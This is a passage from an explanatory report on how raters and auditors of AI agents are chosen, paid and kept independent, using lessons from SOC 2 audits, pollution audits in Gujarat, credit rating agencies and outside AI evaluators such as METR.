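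These measures deal directly with copied reports, and they apply to every accounting firm that issues SOC 2 reports, not only those that worked with Delve. But they mostly correct problems after they occur. An auditor that starts cutting corners just after its review could issue reports for almost three years before the next review. At 1,000 reports a year, about 3,000 companies would have one of its reports by then.

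Accountants can also lose their licences, but that depends on state boards. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, doubts that anyone is clearly responsible for policing reports on private companies. Oliver compares the problem to BF Borgers, an audit firm that American regulators accused of fabricating audit records behind more than 1,500 filings by public companies. Inspectors had earlier found faults in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined, yet the firm faced little punishment for years. Public companies have a dedicated audit regulator, but private companies buying SOC 2 reports do not.

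Maner Costerisan's *Peer Review Newsletter* describes a new annual questionnaire, launched on 1 June, in which firms report to the AICPA the emerging kinds of work they do or are considering. The AICPA is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge, which would help buyers only if weak firms could not get one.

Buyers can already look up some peer review results. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio 2026), the compliance software company Secureframe collected 24,041 public peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. A good peer review is only modest evidence of a firm's quality, especially if it predates the AICPA's new instructions.

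### Payment terminals and stolen card numbers

People had a similar argument about security products long before SOC 2. The Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and a national authority normally reviews the work before it issues a certificate.

In 2008 the Cambridge researchers Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two card terminals widely used in British shops. With a paperclip or a needle, they could tap the line between the card and the terminal and record the card's details and the customer's PIN. The banking industry had described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", but the British government body that ran the certification scheme had never certified them. A laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but the government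 body had not reviewed the evaluation, and few customers would have noticed the difference between "evaluated" and "certified".

Murdoch, Anderson and Mike Bond returned to such failures in *How Certification Systems Fail* in 2012. The terminals' evaluation had problems beyond the laboratory's fee. Without the authority's review, nobody independent checked it, and the researchers could not read the evaluation reports to find out how the laboratory had missed the fault. Since February 2025 the European Union has run its own scheme based on the Common Criteria. Its laboratories are accredited and work under national supervision, but manufacturers still choose and pay them.

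For payment companies, the problem was establishing whether an audit had failed at all. Businesses that handle card data must meet a security standard set by the card companies, and large ones usually hire an approved assessor to check them each year. Heartland, an American payment processor, had passed its assessment before it disclosed a very large theft of card data in January 2009. Its chief executive blamed the assessors, but a Visa executive said that year that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

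Visa's argument could excuse almost any assessor, because the assessor can always say that the company changed after the audit. A company that was compliant in March may not be in June, and investigators who know how thieves got in can usually find a rule that the company was breaking when the breach happened. Target, the American retailer, said it was certified in September 2013, only weeks before thieves stole about 40 million card numbers. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm that they said had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case.

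In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine security assessors to explain how they worked with the companies they assessed and what other services they sold them. The commission was interested in the same conflict of interest that Baghai and Becker found among India's rating agencies, which gave better ratings to their consulting clients.

### When the same firms audit AI agents

Schellman, Sensiba, Coalfire and BSI audit ordinary security controls and have moved into AIUC-1. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two other audit firms, so working in both areas is no reason to suspect these four of signing copied reports. They bring good experience of security audits, but they face customers who are used to buying audits quickly and cheaply.

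The AICPA's peer review may not cover this new work, because it applies to engagements that accountants perform under particular professional standards and excludes consulting. A peer reviewer could examine an AIUC-1 audit that an accountant carries out as a formal attestation, but not a separate AIUC-1 report or one from a firm such as BSI, which is not an accounting firm. The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC could bring more of the work under review, depending on which standards the accountants follow for the AIUC-1 half.

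AIUC-1 auditors rely on AIUC's test results, much as SOC 2 auditors rely on evidence that software collects. No one has accused AIUC of writing an auditor's conclusions or inventing a result. But if AIUC made a mistake, such as testing an agent without one of its tools connected, an auditor who only read the results would probably repeat the error in their report.

AIUC has one advantage over the SOC 2 market because it sees every audit report and could spot identical ones without waiting for a leak. A customer-service agent and an accounting agent use different tools and data, so the same risks and findings in both reports would be suspicious. AIUC could also see which auditors finish much faster than others or never record an exception.

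It is less certain whether AIUC would act on such a pattern, because doing so would mean disciplining a firm that was helping it grow.

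## Who should choose and pay the rater?

Vendors of AI agents usually choose and pay their own raters. In an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when the rated company does neither. They changed the arrangement for randomly selected factories and kept it the same for the others, so their evidence is stronger than any from the bond market.

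### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for the audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

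The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. The researchers had raised the money for the study.
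- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeat visits were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee did not change.

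The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants without telling the auditors in advance, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
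| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants put most dust readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, presumably because a very low figure would have looked odd and a high one would have upset the client. They reported only 7% of these plants as over the dust limit, while 59% were over it in the back-checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors still placed too many readings just under the limit.

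Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research centre, reports a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

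Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The pattern of penalties probably explains this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate ratings of AI agents would likewise improve the agents only if buyers refused low-scoring ones or paid less for them.

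### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether it mattered more that plants could not choose their auditors, that they did not pay them, or that somebody checked the auditors' work.

Reported pollution in the new system fell as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced it for all the plants at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

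Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the new system. Higher income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm with more money could have done better work for all its clients.

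Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes to how auditors are assigned, paid and checked depend on one another. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If back-checks are the only change, a lenient auditor still attracts clients. If auditors are randomly assigned at the old price, they won't have enough money to take the samples. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

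Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and according to J-PAL the plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, so they can neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee. A vendor's payment may similarly do less harm if the vendor can't choose the rater and pays the same amount whatever the result.

The state adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders had also approved back-checks by academics, but as of 2019 officials were only reading through the audit reports, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that they may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have influenced the decision. Nobody appears to have measured whether the reports have stayed accurate without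 the back-checks. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing.

Back-checks can add little to the cost of a rating. Suppose a full assessment of an AI agent costs $50,000 and a back-check costs $20,000. Checking one agent in five at random would add an average of $4,000 per agent, or 8%. A rater that inflated ten ratings would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. The vendor would have to keep the tested version available for a few weeks, or the rater could blame any difference on an update.

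AI agent vendors would be harder to keep in a scheme that assigns raters than the plants in Gujarat were. A plant that did not submit an audit risked closure, yet about 30% of the plants in the study failed to submit one each year. The rate was similar under both systems, so the stricter audits did not drive plants away. AI agent certificates are voluntary, and a vendor that disliked its assigned rater could go to a scheme that let it choose. An assignment scheme for agents would need an organiser that vendors can't easily avoid.

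| Arrangement | Who chooses the rater | Who pays | Who could run it for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-pays | Buyers | Buyers | A large buyers' group |
| Public assignment | A board | Vendors, at a fixed fee | A regulator |
| Compulsory rotation | The vendor, with a time limit | The vendor | A regulator or the certifier |
| Payment by intermediaries | The intermediary | The intermediary | An agent marketplace or an insurer |
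| Consumer or university ratings | The organisation that publishes them | Members, donors or research funders | A consumer group and a university |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Vendors jointly | An independent nonprofit |

### When the users of a rating pay

Ratings paid for by investors give earlier warnings, but they are not always more accurate. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately. Because the comparison involves only two firms, Rapid Ratings' advantage could come from a better method as well as from being paid by subscribers.

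Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often. Differences among the issuer-paid agencies therefore mattered about as much as who paid.

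Investor-paid ratings may do more good by putting pressure on issuer-paid agencies. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating...* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover the same companies. The sample contained 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's summary (2014). Once Egan-Jones covered a company, S&P's rating of it responded about three times as strongly to changes in its risk of default. Investors also reacted more to S&P's downgrades.

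Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked them just as their finances were drawing more interest from everyone, including S&P. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own, which suggests that it feared looking too generous. Fitch's growth had the opposite effect on S&P in Becker and Milbourn's study, perhaps because Fitch, unlike Egan-Jones, competed with S&P for issuers' fees.

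The rated companies may have responded too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began rating their companies, but not after S&P did.

Investors have their own reasons to want a biased rating. In the experiment summarised by CLS Blue Sky Blog, business students acting as analysts saw the output of a rating model, then rated a company higher if an important client had invested in it and lower if the client had bet against it. The bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for telling the regulator that it did not know what its subscribers had invested in, although staff had passed this information to the firm's founder and main analyst, Sean Egan, at least three times.

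Egan-Jones has faced more questions since it expanded into private credit. In November 2025 the SEC was investigating whether its executives had put commercial pressure on ratings (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices*, 2025). Its former chief risk officer, Michael Brawer, alleges in a lawsuit that analysts faced pressure to change ratings to win clients, which the firm denies (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own*, 2025). In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from a rule against rating any client that provides 10% or more of its revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). An investor-paid rater can evidently also come to depend on a large client.

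The main weakness of having investors pay for ratings is that others can learn the ratings without paying. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but can't take over the market, partly because other investors free-ride on its subscribers. The two agencies also duplicate each other's work, which leaves society worse off in the model.

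The credit rating market has developed much as this model predicts. In 2011, according to Hamilton (2011), only three of the ten agencies registered with the SEC had traditionally relied on subscribers' fees, and two of those were moving towards charging issuers. By March 2024 the three largest agencies, all of which charge issuers, took 91% of the industry's revenue (Congressional Research Service (2024)).

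A buyers' group, perhaps one that grew out of the AIUC-1 consortium, could run an investor-pays system for AI agents. Suppose 250 companies split the cost of testing the 20 agents they used most, at $100,000 per agent. The total would be $2 million, or $8,000 a year for each company, which would be worth paying if each valued the ratings at $20,000. But if more than 150 companies stopped paying because they could read the results for free, the rest would each owe more than $20,000, and the group would probably collapse.

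Keeping the ratings private would reduce free riding, but it would also hide them from small buyers, who can least afford their own tests. A better solution might be to publish the grades and give only members the detailed findings, such as which attacks worked and which settings stopped them.

Subscriber-paid agencies usually work without the issuer's confidential information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010). A buyers' group would be in a stronger position, because its members already have contracts with the vendors and could refuse to renew them unless the rater got access to the model's version history and logs.

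The group's members would have a conflict of interest similar to that of investors. A bank that had installed an agent in all its branches would not want the agent to get a low grade, which might force the bank to replace it or explain itself to a regulator. A company negotiating a discount on an agent might welcome a low grade. Some members, including banks and software companies, may also sell agents. The group could reduce these problems by hiding from the rater which members use which agents.

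### A public board that assigns the rater

The United States came close to assigning raters by law. In May 2010, the Senate passed a proposal by Senator Al Franken under which issuers of structured securities, such as CDOs, would no longer choose the agency for the first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened the proposal. The version in the U.S. Code (2010) directed the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then create an assignment system, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But the SEC had to act only as it judged "necessary or appropriate in the public interest", so it could decide not to create the system.

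The SEC's staff published their study on 18 December 2012. It compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a public roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and rating agencies supported assignment but most securitisation companies opposed it. The SEC never adopted the assignment system. Earlier in 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, had counted seven alternative ways to pay rating agencies, none of them in use.

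One alternative in the study was to strengthen an existing SEC rule that makes issuers share their data with agencies they did not hire, so that those agencies can publish ratings the issuer did not order. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, an opinion article in a financial magazine, calls the rule a "damp squib" because agencies had little interest in working without pay. A rule that gave rival raters access to AI agents would probably have the same problem unless the raters were also paid.

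Congress never tested assignment, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from Gujarat. In both cases the rated companies had reasons to resist. Gujarat's plants challenged their audit requirement in court and lost, while the securitisation industry's regulator was free to leave the rules unchanged.

A financial regulator could start with AI agents that approve loans or move customers' money. Vendors would apply to a board, which would draw a rater from those qualified to test that kind of agent, and the vendor would pay a fixed fee in advance. Drawing from all raters would be a mistake, since a firm that knows how to attack a voice agent may know little about trading software. The board would also need to decide what the rating covers, or the vendor could leave out the agent's riskiest function.

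Randomly assigned raters have little reason to do more than the minimum, because good work doesn't bring them more clients. Gujarat's bonus addressed this by paying for accuracy, and a board could also give more assignments to raters whose results matched the back-checks. But a strict formula for these rewards might lead raters to run only the standard attacks that a back-checker was likely to repeat, and so miss unusual faults.

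The board could become a source of bias. Raters would lobby it for assignments, and its officials might hope to work for a rater later. Officials would also be embarrassed if an agent failed soon after the rater they chose had passed it. Another risk, which Congress told the SEC to examine, is that government assignment of raters might create moral hazard. Buyers might assume a public board had approved the product and check less for themselves.

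### Compulsory rotation

Rotation lets the rated company choose its rater but limits how long it can keep the same firm. In the European Union, Regulation 537/2014 generally limits an accounting firm to ten years as auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer, although countries may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids. A 2013 EU regulation generally requires a change of rating agency after four years, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securitised debts, and it exempts small agencies.

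Rotation limits what an auditor can earn by pleasing one client, and a successor may discover what the previous auditor overlooked. Mählmann found that companies that had been with the same rating agency for longer had higher ratings, which gives some support to rotation. The United States considered compulsory auditor rotation before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour, but Congress left it out of the act.

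Gujarat's old system required plants to rotate auditors after at most three years in a row, but auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Plants also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation might work better if someone other than the plant made that choice.

Rotation also requires each new auditor to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where this takes a lot of effort, as in financial audits. The same probably applies to complicated agents. If learning about an agent costs a rater $30,000, replacing the rater every year costs $30,000 a year, while replacing it every three years costs an average of $10,000 a year.

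AIUC could require vendors to rotate among AIUC-1 auditors without waiting for a law. It now has several accredited firms, so each vendor could change auditor every three years. But AIUC would still run the technical tests and issue every certificate. To bring in new testers as well, AIUC would have to let another laboratory run some of the tests, and it would lose control over part of its product.

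### Marketplaces and insurers

A GlobalCapital article argues that the banks that arrange and trade bonds should own and fund a rating agency. These banks benefit from ratings because investors buy and trade rated bonds more readily. Each bank would want top grades for its own deals, but the others would not want its weak deals to damage the agency's reputation. Another GlobalCapital article, *Investors should not just pay for rating agencies, but own them*, argues instead for mutual ownership by large groups of investors.

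There seems to be no evidence that agencies owned by arranging banks would be strict. Arrangers in the subprime mortgage market pressed the agencies to approve larger AAA tranches, which is a reason to doubt it. Banks with similar deals to sell might not hold one another to strict standards if they all gained from lenient ones.

The closest equivalent for AI agents is an online marketplace where companies buy them, such as those run by Amazon Web Services and Salesforce. A marketplace could choose the rater, pay it from sales commissions and refuse to list unrated agents. Vendors that depend on the marketplace for customers could not easily leave. The marketplace also receives refund requests and complaints, so it could notice when highly rated agents kept failing.

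A marketplace that chose its own rater would lose money whenever a strict rating led it to remove an agent. If it takes a 15% commission, removing an agent with $2 million in annual sales would cost it $300,000 a year, six times a $50,000 rating fee. Removing a small vendor's agent with $20,000 in sales would cost it only $3,000, so the marketplace might be strict with small vendors and lenient with its bestsellers. Many operators also sell their own agents, so they would be choosing the rater for their competitors.

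One way to reduce this conflict is to let the marketplace pay but have a buyers' group choose the rater and set the minimum score for a listing. The marketplace would still control how prominently it displayed the result.

An insurer could also choose and pay the rater before it covers an agent. An insurer that pays the claims itself has a stronger reason than a marketplace to want accurate ratings, though only of the faults its policies cover.

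The insurer might also keep good test results to itself, because a rival could use them to offer the vendor a cheaper policy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that insurers instead lower premiums for companies that get a credible independent assessment. They accept that this is harder for AI than for cars, since one AI failure could affect many customers at once.

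### Consumer groups and universities

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, has long bought the products it reviews and published the results for its members. Its Innovation Lab is now working with Stanford University on the Loyal Agents project, which looks at whether an agent serves its user's interests. A loyal shopping agent, for example, would not steer its user towards a shop that paid a commission.

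Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes two parts of the project that bear on trust ratings. In one, a language model judges an agent's behaviour in a set of scenarios against the project's handbook and looks for signs of risk, first in simulated settings and then in real ones. The other aims to create an open and neutral service that would rate what agents can do, how well they perform and whether they meet legal duties such as care and loyalty, with cryptographic protection to make the ratings hard to forge. These are still aims, and the lab has not shown how well its judge agrees with people or with other judges. Messing found that the choice of AI judge accounted for much of the variation in safety scores, which is a reason to check that agreement first.

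A university and a consumer group have no certificates to sell, so vendors can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. Their main problem is funding. Testing an agent once a quarter at $25,000 a time costs $100,000 a year, so rating 100 agents would cost $10 million a year. If members paid $50 a year, the service would need 200,000 members just to cover the testing. Grants could help at the start, but few funders want to pay for the same tests every year.

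Donations from AI companies would bring back part of the conflict. A university may also depend on those companies for research money, computing power or jobs for its graduates. The Stanford lab plans to bring companies together to set industry standards, which could make the tests more realistic but would also give vendors a say in how the service judges them. Publishing who funds the service and who helped write each test would at least let buyers assess these conflicts.

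Consumer groups can also rate some agents more easily than others. They can open an account with a public shopping assistant and test it like any other customer. To test an agent that processes insurance claims inside a company, they would need its buyers to give them access.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund for independent assessments of general-purpose AI models. The largest AI companies would contribute in proportion to their investment, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on such models. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the assessors.

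Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could provide the initial funding. Assessors would have to show experience and good security, and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. Nobody has tested the proposal, although its central pool resembles the one in Gujarat.

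A fund for AI agents would need a different formula, because many vendors are small and spend little on infrastructure. The fund could charge vendors a share of the revenue from their agents. If 1,000 vendors earned an average of $5 million a year from their agents and paid 0.5%, the fund would have $25 million a year, enough for 500 assessments at $50,000. Large vendors would subsidize the assessments of small ones. The fund would have to decide which agents to assess first, preferably those that could do the most harm rather than those whose vendors asked for a certificate.

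Pooling vendors' payments weakens the link between one vendor's payment and its own result, but the industry as a whole still pays for the ratings. The administrator might avoid a test that nearly every agent would fail, because all the contributors would object. A dominant vendor could also gain influence by threatening to leave. If it provided 30% of the money, its departure would remove the funding for 150 of the fund's 500 assessments. A legal obligation to contribute would remove that threat, and a voluntary fund could reduce it by asking for several years' contributions in advance.

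## What rules keep a rater independent?

Most vendors of AI agents will probably keep choosing and paying their own raters, because no regulator, buyers' group or pooled fund appears to have taken over either job. So buyers depend on rules about how the rater works. Certifiers of factories and products have followed such rules for decades, and AI researchers have recently proposed their own.

### What accreditation requires

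An accredited certifier must meet an international standard for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify management systems, including those that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to firms that certify products, processes and services, so it would be the closest fit for a certificate for a single agent.

Both standards restrict advice because it can threaten impartiality. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, neither a certifier nor a company it controls may sell consultancy on management systems to anyone. A consultant who has helped a company must normally wait two years before auditing it. A certifier that has done a company's internal audits normally waits two years before certifying it. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may not design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients.

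An auditor may still tell a vendor what is wrong. If a vendor has no procedure for withdrawing a faulty model, the auditor can record that as a gap but cannot write the procedure. Some firms sell readiness reviews before an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and these are acceptable if they only find gaps and leave the solutions to the vendor.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars a certifier from marketing its audits together with a consultant's services, and requires it to act if a consultant claims that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with that certifier. Companies that promise a SOC 2 report within days and then refer customers to a friendly accountant could hardly operate under these rules.

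The standards also bar the people who carried out an audit from deciding whether to grant the certificate. An auditor who has spent weeks with a vendor's staff may want the vendor to pass, and a colleague who only reads the file has less reason to. The rule protects against personal loyalty, but it does little about the firm's interest in keeping the client, because both people work for the same firm and depend on the same fees.

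ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adapts ISO/IEC 17021-1 to AI management systems. It mainly adds requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend.

Accreditors enforce these rules by visiting the certifier's office, usually every year, reading a sample of client files and watching some audits in progress. The certifier knows which audits the accreditor will watch. TÜV Rheinland had official recognition as a certifier throughout the years it missed PIP's unapproved silicone.

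### Proposals for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. It covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not the thousands of firms that build agents on top of them, but most of its rules would suit agents too. Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. Nobody forces AI companies to commission evaluations or to report them against a particular standard, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) noted in January.

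Several of the proposed rules resemble those for accredited certifiers. Auditors would keep assurance work strictly apart from consulting, and people moving between an auditor and an AI company would observe a cooling-off period. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. A complete ban on shares could leave too few experts, because many have worked at AI companies. Recent employees could still help with a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

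Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. In other professions, a common warning line is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm with equally large clients needs at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a specialist firm could not meet either limit by auditing them alone, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. Auditors of agents have many more potential clients, but an auditor that earned $600,000 a year from one large software company would still need total fees of $6 million to stay within 10%.

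An auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The paper acknowledges that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. It recommends research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, but doesn't choose among them because there is little evidence on how they work. With 2026 almost over, vendors still pay for agent certificates.

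Standard contracts would make rating shopping harder. AI companies now negotiate the terms of each evaluation privately, and sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. If every auditor insisted on the same access and the same right to report, a company could not get better terms by going elsewhere. The paper also proposes letting auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected, which would make it harder for a vendor to leave out its riskiest function.

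Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards a government would approve. It could repeat an audit with the same access as the original auditor and withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. To keep it from serving one government or the industry, several governments could appoint its board members, people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on the board, and its funding would come from varied sources.

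The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and from UL Solutions, which certifies products, as well as AIUC's co-founder Dattani and its researcher Trout. These contributors would gain from a larger audit market, which is a reason for some caution about how urgently the paper recommends one. That reason doesn't apply to the strict line between auditing and consulting, which would rule out the help that AIUC gives vendors before it tests their agents. The paper states that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim, so its support for this line isn't a commitment by AIUC.

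Evaluators have also written a shorter set of minimum conditions for themselves. Eight organisations, including Transluce, METR, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires that evaluators' payment doesn't depend on their findings and that they decide their own methods. They also have to disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked, what they aren't allowed to publish, and any conflict of interest, including financial dependence on the company they are evaluating.

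AEF-1 relies on disclosure more than prohibition. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one company can comply by disclosing it, and the reader has to decide how much that matters. The standard is voluntary, and no inspector checks whether an evaluator's disclosures are complete. It can still help buyers, because they would learn from a report if the vendor had refused access to a tool or blocked a paragraph.

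### What governments require

The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, starts with a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, to be written by a consortium that the government convenes. The roadmap also covers assessors' skills and the information they need, and formal certification of individual professionals could follow. The government has set aside £11 million for new methods of assessment. The roadmap does not require vendors to use an assessor who follows the code.

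The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on independence, but they cover few agents. A notified body, the type of certifier that TÜV Rheinland was for breast implants, must be independent of the company whose AI system it assesses, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, and the Act lists consultancy as an activity that could compromise its judgement.

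Most high-risk systems never go to a notified body. The vendor of an agent that screens job applications or assesses borrowers checks its own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

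Brundage and colleagues report that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when the paper appeared.

Some US lawmakers would rather license private verifiers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, after considering whether each organisation was independent enough of the industry. Certified developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

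Such a defence would give developers a strong reason to be certified, and the attorney general could discipline verifiers by withdrawing their designation. But it would also make a lenient certificate as valuable as a strict one. Regulators created the same problem with bonds when they rewarded banks for holding highly rated ones, regardless of how reliable the ratings were. The attorney general's supervision would have to replace much of the pressure that careful buyers might otherwise put on verifiers.

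### Who controls what an evaluator may publish?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators study the companies' models and safety work and do not certify agents for buyers, but the terms they work under show which conflicts remain when the company being assessed doesn't pay.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading developers, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. Transluce, another nonprofit, takes no fee for its work at OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

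The companies being rated still control access to their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften a finding if they fear losing access to the next model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that access also affects the quality of the work, because an evaluator who cannot see how a system works has to choose methods that don't depend on that knowledge.

Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR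 to remove sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

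Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement, since they cannot follow most of the reasoning. METR still disagreed with Anthropic despite the cuts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with the power to veto reports might well have wanted to leave that out.

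METR had weaker terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

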